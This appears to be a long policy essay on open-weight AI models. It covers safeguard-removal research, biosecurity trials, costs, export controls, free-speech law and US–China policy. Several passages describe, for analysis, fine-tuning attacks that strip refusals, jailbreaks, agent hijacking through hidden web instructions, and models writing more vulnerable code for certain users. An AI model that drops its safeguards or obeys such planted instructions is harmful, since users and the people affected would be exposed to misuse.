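Users can often remove a published model's safeguards easily. Hedlin (2026) notes this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, while arguing that America should publish more models. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that last longer. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested defences that had been reported by their inventors to resist fine-tuning, and found that small changes to the test were enough to defeat them. *TamperBench* (2026), by Saad Hossain, Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested 21 open-weight models against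 nine kinds of tampering, with each attack adjusted to suit the model. Some defences did better than others, but a developer can't assume that an attacker will use only the methods the developer has tested.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the larger model could then become. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained that model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. On some biology tests, the retrained model did slightly better than existing open models.

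This is close to a direct test of marginal risk, and other developers could copy it. But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to publish the model. The test also couldn't account for better tools and training methods that somebody might later apply to the same weights.

A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand.

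That is a big improvement, but it would not stop a well-equipped attacker for long. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack needed

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

or less than 12 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. An attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough suitable text and knowing which of it was right. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore offers the most protection against people who couldn't find or recognise the missing information themselves.

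Removing data from training probably works less well for hacking, because the skills needed to attack software are largely the same as those needed to write and repair it. For example, when Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on the company's internal test fell by only about a tenth.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on the American models, for instance through hostile instructions hidden in a web page.

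Resistance to hijacking is valuable in open models too, because hijacking harms honest users, who have no reason to weaken the model's defences. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model CAISI tested. In this respect, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) is right that open systems are not inherently less secure. The jailbreak result matters less, because a determined criminal with the weights can remove a model's refusals however careful its developer was. Better refusals would still deter the many people who use a downloaded model unmodified.

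The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 measured whether it could carry out cyberattacks, not whether it would agree to. Because Kimi K3 failed to turn any of the known Chrome flaws into a full attack, publishing its weights probably added little to what skilled attackers could do to a well-defended browser. Publication may have helped attackers more against small companies, since Kimi K3 once completed the simulated attack on a company's network.

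### What the biology trial measured

Tests of a model's biology knowledge may poorly predict what a person can do in a laboratory with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use leading AI models and one that had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

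AI did not help more people complete the main sequence of tasks. It was finished by 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but chance could explain that difference too. In a later analysis, the same researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

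These novices got no large, obvious benefit, as people who expect little danger from AI can fairly point out, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain or what models released a year later could do. No one has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

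The trial didn't compare open and closed models either. If a future trial found that AI gave novices a large advantage, researchers would still need to know how much of that advantage a person could get from a closed model before its provider noticed.

### What users gain

The most obvious benefit of publishing weights is lower prices. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Any company with servers can offer a model with published weights if the model's licence allows it, and the Manhattan Institute explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers in December that the savings reach companies in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers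 to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The saving is smaller if the cheaper model makes more mistakes. Suppose a programming task costs $3 with a closed model and $0.10 with an open one, the closed model fails one time in ten and the open one two times in ten. If an engineer spends $40 worth of time on each failure, the average costs are

closed: $3 + 0.1 × $40 = $7
open: $0.10 + 0.2 × $40 = $8.10

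so the closed model is cheaper. If each failure costs only $10, the open model is cheaper, at $2.10 against $4. Open models therefore make most sense for large volumes of routine work whose results are easy to check. The figure of 30 also compares hosted prices. The congressional report did not work out what it costs a company to run a model on its own machines, which it has to pay for even when nobody is using them.

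Companies can also adapt the weights to their own needs. Uren reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility".

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send private documents to a provider. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, and a ministry can use a model on a network with no outside connection. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026) adds that if an institution bans outside chatbots without offering a good alternative, employees will paste contracts and customer records into their personal accounts. The article also says that running a model safely takes expensive hardware and considerable expertise. A small hospital with neither might protect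 its patients better with a well-run hosted service.

Publishing weights also helps researchers. Hosted access was not enough to find the hidden goal in the experiment described in the previous section. With published weights, outsiders can also repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, which they may be unable to do once a provider has updated or withdrawn a hosted one. CrowdStrike, a security company, found for example that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet. According to the Manhattan Institute, there is no public evidence that any government has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, and checking a model for one may be impossible. Access to the weights improves the chance of finding such a problem but does not guarantee it.

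Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is still the clearest case of published weights helping cyber defence. Safety filters prevented the company from using the best closed models. According to an Nvidia account reported by Daily Sabah, its staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own servers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They did not have to persuade a provider that they were the victims or send it records of the break-in.

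A programme like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber could have given Hugging Face a closed model with fewer filters, without publishing the weights. But a defender would need approval before an attack or very soon after it starts, and a small company may never think to apply. Hugging Face also managed with GLM-5.2, a model well behind the frontier. The case is a good argument for having capable open models available, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable ones.

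### Protection from a foreign cutoff

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever a foreign government decides. This became an important selling point after an American order shut off Fable 5 in June. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Training a frontier model takes much longer than that, so the order could only have affected the timing and the advertising, but the companies clearly expected foreign customers to be worried about losing access.

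The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a similar argument about a user's own government. If many people hold copies of a model, officials can't cut off access by pressuring one company.

This protection covers only the version a user already has, and a government can stop the release of the next one. Most open models near the frontier are Chinese, so for now the Chinese government has that power. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt these models uncritically would exchange one dependency for another.

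On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, open-source models would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licenses. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that Beijing could later narrow or withdraw that treatment. The draft does not restrict foreigners' use of hosted Chinese models, though a Chinese company could still cut off their access.

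Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed the consequences for other countries that month in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. He saw the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights. A government or company counting on a steady supply of free Chinese models would then have to find another source, train its own or go back to a hosted service.

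China has reasons both to publish frontier weights and to restrict them. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026), also from CNAS, argued in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier. It noted that the Commerce Ministry had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access. But *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says open weights also help China make up for its shortage of chips, because they give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to let companies publish basic models freely, to review frontier models, and to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

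Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared, even though the model exceeds the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters. For now, a cautious foreign customer can download the best current version, test it on its own machines and make sure its software also works with a model from another country.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. CBS News counted more than 70, and by August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to about 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply from its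 chief executive, Dario Amodei, within days of the letter.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines that models run on. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones.

They agree on more than the headlines suggested. Amodei opposes a ban and says open models that lack dangerous abilities are a public good. He accepts that open models widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He points out that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, or about an authoritarian government that trains a powerful model in secret. The letter admits that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

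Their main disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more. The letter argues that to find and respond to threats, defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei replies that this may be wrong for biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence could take years.

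Each side argues from the field that best supports its case. In cybersecurity, one engineer can fix a flaw and send the repair to a billion computers, so giving defenders good tools can help quickly, but vaccines can't be distributed that way. The letter's argument is persuasive for models that can hack, provided that defenders install the repairs, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point about biology. Amodei hasn't shown that current models give attackers an advantage in biology, and Hong and colleagues' trial did not find one. Amodei says tests should settle the matter.

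The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison works for research but less well for repairs. Users of the Linux operating system install corrected versions because they want to be safe. If a published model turns out to help with a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal will keep the old one. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that openness makes safeguards harder to develop. That seems too strong, since researchers can also use open weights to develop safeguards for closed models.

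The letter's argument about concentration is stronger. If a few closed models run much of the economy, an error, break-in or government order at one company could affect millions of people at once. The June shutdown of Fable 5 is an example. Amodei's reply doesn't really address this risk. Several closed providers would reduce it, but one government could have authority over all of them.

They also differ over what should happen before a release. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His approach fits irreversible decisions better, because by the time an open model has caused a demonstrated harm, copies of it are already widespread.

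Even so, some closed models would pass the same tests that equally capable open models failed. A closed model can pass because its filters work and its provider watches for misuse. Testers would have to assume that users of an open model will remove its filters, so it could pass only if its underlying abilities were safe. The gap would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also help Anthropic's business, which is a good reason to have someone independent write and run the tests. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

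### Publishing six or twelve months late

A developer could sell hosted access to a new model first and publish the weights later. In the meantime, defenders would use the model to find and repair flaws, and the developer could watch for unexpected kinds of misuse. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes assigning each model one of several levels of openness based on a risk assessment.

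The benefit of a delay ends when anyone else publishes an equally capable model. If the developer waits D months and the best open models trail it by L months, then defenders gain

the smaller of D and L

compared with immediate publication. The lags measured earlier were mostly four to eight months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure in the middle, about six and a half months, for China's best models.

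Assume, as before, that defenders with quickly updated software fix half of their remaining serious flaws every two months, and that operators of power grids and similar systems take a year to fix half. The results are:

| Lag of open models | Delay in publishing | Time gained | Flaws fixed in quickly updated software | Flaws fixed in slowly updated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 75% | 21% |
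| 4 months | 12 months | 4 months | 75% | 21% |
| 8 months | 6 months | 6 months | 88% | 29% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 8 months | 94% | 37% |

Doubling the delay from six months to twelve gives defenders at most two more months, and no extra time if open models lag by four months. It also removes most of the benefit of publishing, because after a year the developer's model would be four to eight months behind the best open ones, and few people would have a reason to download it. If the lag is eight months, a six-month delay is a reasonable compromise, because users still get a model that is ahead of every open rival. A developer could instead publish when an equally capable open model appears, which gives defenders as much time as any delay could.

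The delay achieves nothing in several situations:

- Equally capable open models already exist. When Mistral published Large 4, two open Chinese models already scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Unless Large 4 was unusually good at something dangerous, waiting would have protected nobody.
- Defenders can't use the model, or don't repair what it finds. The months then pass without making anyone safer.
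- Attackers already have the ability, because someone has stolen the weights or found a reliable jailbreak of the hosted version.

A delay by the leading open developer can be more useful than these examples suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of the next open models in October. If Moonshot had waited six months to publish it, and no other developer had published an equally capable model in that time, defenders would have had six months more than the lag behind the American models already gave them. Moonshot would have given up some of the attention and outside development that publication brings, and it has no obvious reason to do that for foreign defenders.

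Amodei expects a defence against biological weapons to take years, so even eight months is short by comparison. A developer that finds its model can help make such weapons has to keep the weights closed unless it can remove the ability in a lasting way before publishing. But a rival could still publish a model with the same ability a few months later.

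## How publication and use of open weights could be restricted

A developer can choose not to publish its weights. A government that wants to prevent publication, or to limit the use of weights already published, has to impose a rule at some point between the developer and the user. Developers usually upload the weights first to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. A cloud company or another business then downloads and runs them, sometimes for a government agency.

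| Point of control | What a rule could stop | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Publication by any developer the government can punish | Leaks, or publication from another country |
| Hosting site | Easy downloads by ordinary users | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks, altered copies |
| Cloud provider | Large-scale use on rented chips | Their own machines, foreign clouds, smaller models |
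| Business customer | Open use by law-abiding companies | Products whose suppliers don't say which model is inside |
| Government purchasing | Use by agencies and their contractors | The same products, bought without checking |

### The release decision and the hosting site

A rule that applies before a model's weights are published can keep them from criminals as well as from honest users, because nobody outside the company has a copy yet. The government could require tests before publication, as Amodei wants, or allow developers to share the weights only with vetted recipients. Restricted sharing works only if every recipient keeps the weights secure, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company shared them this way.

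Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

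The bigger difficulty for the United States is that the best open weights come from China, so an American rule would not change the best model a criminal can download.

Once a model is public, a government can order a hosting site to remove it. This stops people who would not bother to look elsewhere. But if 10,000 people have already downloaded the file and 99.9% of them obey an order to delete it, ten copies remain, and any one of them could be used to republish the model. Alibaba also runs a large hosting site, ModelScope, which an American order would not reach.

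Altered copies are even harder to remove. A site can recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the hash. To find fine-tuned versions, the site would have to compare the weights themselves, and compressing a model or merging it with another makes that comparison less reliable. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from just one model family, Alibaba's Qwen.

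### Cloud providers and the remaining chokepoints

Few users own a machine that can run a very large model, so a government could restrict the use of certain models by forbidding cloud companies to run them, or could make the companies verify who their customers are.

How well this works depends on what the provider sells. A company that runs the model and sells its answers can log requests and ban a customer, much as Anthropic can. A company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has loaded, and the encrypted processing that protects weights from thieves would also hide them from the provider. A criminal gang or a foreign state can avoid both kinds of company by buying an eight-processor machine, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. A lone attacker probably can't afford one, but a smaller model may be enough.

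Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Existing law offers several candidates, and the most obvious are the chips and rented computing that the November rule covers, because they stay scarce no matter how many people have the weights.

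Skilled help is also scarce, and American export rules restrict the help that US citizens and companies may give to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, even when the item involved is not itself controlled. An American engineer could therefore need a license to help such a service adapt a model that anyone may download. The rules don't restrict the service's own engineers, some of whom will be very skilled.

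Existing export controls also affect ordinary businesses that use Chinese models. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that the way a company interacts with such a model can create a risk of violating these controls. For example, an American engineer who pastes controlled chip designs into a chatbot that Zhipu runs in China sends them abroad to a company on the Entity List. If the engineer runs Zhipu's published weights on the company's own machine instead, nothing goes abroad. Current rules therefore give American companies a reason to download Chinese models rather than use them through Chinese servers. Downloading is safer for the companies' secrets, but it makes their use of the models harder for anyone to monitor.

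### The exemption for published material

Export controls are easier to apply to chips and services than to weights, partly because American export law generally doesn't cover published material. Unclassified technology and software fall outside it once anyone can get them and is free to pass them on. An engineer may need a license to email an unpublished design to one colleague in India, but usually doesn't need one to post it on a public website.

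Public files are exempt from export controls because the controls are meant to keep things from foreigners who don't have them, and licensing each recipient makes no sense once a file is public. The exemption also protects scientists, who would otherwise need permission to publish their results.

The Biden administration took the same approach when it left open weights out of the Diffusion Rule. The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that BIS justified this on practical grounds, saying the benefits of publishing these models without a license "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room to change the policy later.

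BIS could make that change itself, because the exemption for weights comes from its own regulations. It has narrowed the exemption before: since 2020, it has kept export controls on files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun, even after someone posts them online. Weights are similar in that people mostly download them to run them rather than read them. But a new exception could stop publication only from places where American law applies, and opponents would certainly challenge it in court.

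### Are weights speech?

Challengers would rely on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", meaning rules that require permission before someone may speak or publish. If weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them looks like a prior restraint.

The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials told him he needed an export license. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code was speech.

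In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one. It objected mainly to the licensing process, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final answer, and did not allow courts to review a refusal. But the full court decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before a new ruling, so *Bernstein* never became a binding precedent.

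Even the cancelled opinion offers limited help to someone who wants to publish weights. The judges stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and they did not hold that all software is speech. Nobody writes weights, and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues on these grounds that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

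Another article in Lawfare takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. Restrictions would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government would have to show that they serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. This argument gives a lot of weight to the training data, but a model trained on engineering manuals to control a power station would still be mostly a tool.

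Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that weights may have some First Amendment protection but many safety laws could still stand. Past cases about code fit this view best. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the ban because the ban targeted what the program did. This ruling contradicts the claim in *The Open Weight Paradox* that courts have consistently given code full protection.

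Courts often judge such rules by a test from the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, sets out the test's four conditions. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule, the rule must further an important interest, that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must restrict speech no more than necessary.

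A licensing requirement for models that substantially help people make biological weapons could probably survive a First Amendment challenge, if officials had good tests and left other models alone. A ban on Chinese models would be more vulnerable if its supporters justified it by the content of the models' output. The Manhattan Institute cites as one danger CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That may be a good reason not to choose DeepSeek, but banning a model for spreading propaganda would suppress expression. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

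Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, has a practical answer to the uncertainty. He argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The usual model for such protections is another 1965 case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Applied to weights, its requirements would be roughly these:

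- Officials must decide within a short, fixed time.
- If they want to forbid publication, they must go to court themselves and prove their case.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule quickly.

Under the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning, a licensing rule would also need precise criteria, such as a score on a named test, so that officials cannot refuse a license because they dislike the developer.

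These protections reduce safety somewhat. Officials who need three months to test a model can't do it properly in 30 days, and a judge may not understand the results. But a developer can start the tests before applying. Courts would also uphold this kind of system more often than one built on unexplained letters like Lutnick's.

### What a ban on Chinese models would involve

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives three cases that a law would have to settle: an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and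 a modified version hosted in Europe.

The main problem with the local server is detecting it. Someone running downloaded weights sends nothing to the developer, so investigators would have to search the machine or rely on an employee to report it. The improved model raises a harder problem, because the law has to define which models it covers. A law covering every model derived from a Chinese one would ban Anysphere's coding model, an American product. But if the law exempted improved models, anyone could fine-tune a model for a few hours and claim the exemption. The law could instead require that the improvements account for some minimum share of the total training computation, but the company would have to prove how much it had used.

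A law could easily forbid Americans to use the version hosted in Europe. To enforce it, the government would have to block websites or punish users, and customers may not know which model a European service runs.

The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The power rests on an emergency law that does not let the president restrict "informational materials". Partly for this reason, two federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether model weights would count as informational materials. Congress can avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but it relied on the danger that TikTok would collect Americans' data for China, which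 hardly applies to a model running on an American company's own machine.

A ban would greatly reduce lawful commercial use, because large companies would obey it. It would also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The Atlantic Council cites a survey of founders in the network of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Criminals and foreign spies would keep their copies, so a ban makes much more sense as a way to limit dependence on China than to prevent attacks.

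### American policy at the end of 2026

By December the United States had neither banned private companies from using Chinese open models nor imposed the sanctions it had threatened over distillation. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China made the most comprehensive proposals, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

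The committees' main usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models. According to Uren, 60% of the tokens requested from America through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" real use, because companies also run these models on their own machines.

The figure could mislead in the other direction too. People who use a router are shopping around, while many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers buy directly. Tokens also say little about money. If closed models cost 30 times as much per token, the most extreme price difference the committees report, open models' share of spending would be

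0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 30) ≈ 5%

So Chinese models may do much of the cheap, high-volume work but little of the work companies pay most for. That still matters if the cheap work includes customer service for millions of people, but it falls far short of making the whole economy dependent on Chinese models.

The committees make 12 recommendations. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, they include:

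- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- an end to the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them
- standards for identifying where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- better sharing of intelligence about AI threats, with CISA coordinating reports of AI-related cyber incidents and an independent board investigating serious ones
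- tougher action against distillation, and a closer look at American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers
- a national effort to develop American open-weight models, and common standards with allies.

None of these had become law. The committees found no attack or leak resulting from the three companies' use of Chinese models. Uren calls the report's treatment of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted and checks model files before using them.

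There is better evidence for caution in government work. The Manhattan Institute reports that in a June test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. This doesn't prove that anyone intended the effect, since models pick up many odd associations in training. An agency could also scan the code and keep the user's identity out of the prompt, but if it can choose another model, it has little reason to take the risk.

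Procurement is also the easiest place to act, because a government can choose its own software without new powers over private citizens and with few free-speech objections. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems, and the committees want to extend this to other Chinese developers. Naming one company at a time leaves others unrestricted. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

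A broader ban would not work without the bill of materials. An agency may buy a program from an American supplier that built it on Qwen, or hire a contractor whose programmers use a tool based on Kimi. Suppliers can describe their models accurately only if they know what their own suppliers used. An inspector who has the weights can often detect that a model is closely derived from a known one, but an inspector of a hosted product sees only its answers.

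A lighter measure would be to make private companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed this, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Airbnb, for example, would have to post on its website that its customer service agent runs on Qwen. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

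A disclosure requirement would leave companies free to choose which models they use, and courts accept requirements to publish plain facts about a product more readily than bans. It would mostly affect companies that care about their public reputation. A traveller might avoid Airbnb after reading a disclosure notice, but a small firm that sells software to other firms could lose nothing. The notice would also not distinguish a model on Airbnb's own servers from a service run from Beijing unless it said where customers' data went, which is probably what most customers would want to know.

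### China's control over its own releases

China's government has the most power over the best open weights because it can intervene before they are released. So far it has mostly let publication continue. In July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "encourage open-source", The Wire China reported. The draft export controls from October would give Beijing a formal way to stop a release.

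Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the thresholds in China's draft controls: 10²⁶ operations of training computation, 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. The draft separately covers core technology from models trained on important Chinese data. Weights that are already public would be exempt, according to an analysis that Shivam cites.

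If each threshold applied separately, they would cover very different models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-seventeenth of the computation set by the first threshold, so that threshold alone might miss a very capable Chinese model. A developer could stay under the parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking threshold is harder to avoid, because a developer would have to make its model worse or keep it off the leaderboards. Either would reduce the attention the company gets, which is one of the main benefits of publishing.

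The Commerce Ministry says that under its streamlined treatment of open-source models, it would clear a model as soon as the developer files. The rule would work as a register of releases if clearance is automatic, but developers would effectively need a license if officials can hold up a filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the process would mean in practice. He also thought that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

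Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, after Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing wants it known that it can cut off the supply of open models, even though it isn't doing so. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed may matter as much, because a company that expects to earn more from hosted access has a reason to stop publishing weights without a government order.

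If the Chinese government restricted access to China's best weights, that would keep them from American criminals more effectively than any American ban could. American companies would also lose the models that their own government worries about, and the next-best open weights would have a much larger market.

### Supplying an alternative

The United States could compete with Chinese models instead of restricting them. Uren prefers this to "just throwing sand in the gears" of China's open-weight models, and he expects American firms to keep turning to China until they have a good domestic alternative.

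American companies already publish some open models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, according to Reuters. In March, Nvidia announced a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity and others to pool data, research and computing for open models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, American models made up 36.5% of downloads on Hugging Face and Chinese models 41%, according to the Manhattan Institute, a smaller gap than in the OpenRouter figures. Their licences differ more. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

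The computing cost of the final training run is not the main obstacle. The run that produced Kimi K2.5 took about 224,000 H100 chip-days by the earlier estimate. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip an hour, that comes to

224,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $11 million

Experiments, staff and data could easily multiply this cost by ten, and a newer model would cost more. A government could still afford it, but would find it harder to find a company willing to give away a model that competes with its own paid service.

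*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, September 2026) describes a bill that would try to shift demand by promoting the adoption of American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Publicity may persuade a bank or a hospital, but Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Such companies will switch only when an American model does well on these measures.

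The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading AI companies antitrust protection in return for scheduled releases of tested models, to increase the supply of open models. The companies have asked Congress for that protection so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. A schedule would help businesses that build on an open model, because they want to know that a successor will follow, and American releases have so far been voluntary and irregular.

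The Manhattan Institute admits that the published models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to release and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property, and that few models would qualify. Given the lag measured earlier, a year-old flagship would already be worse than the best open Chinese models, so a company would have to publish models only a few months old, which it may still be selling. Anyone with those weights could also distil the models more effectively than they could through hosted access.

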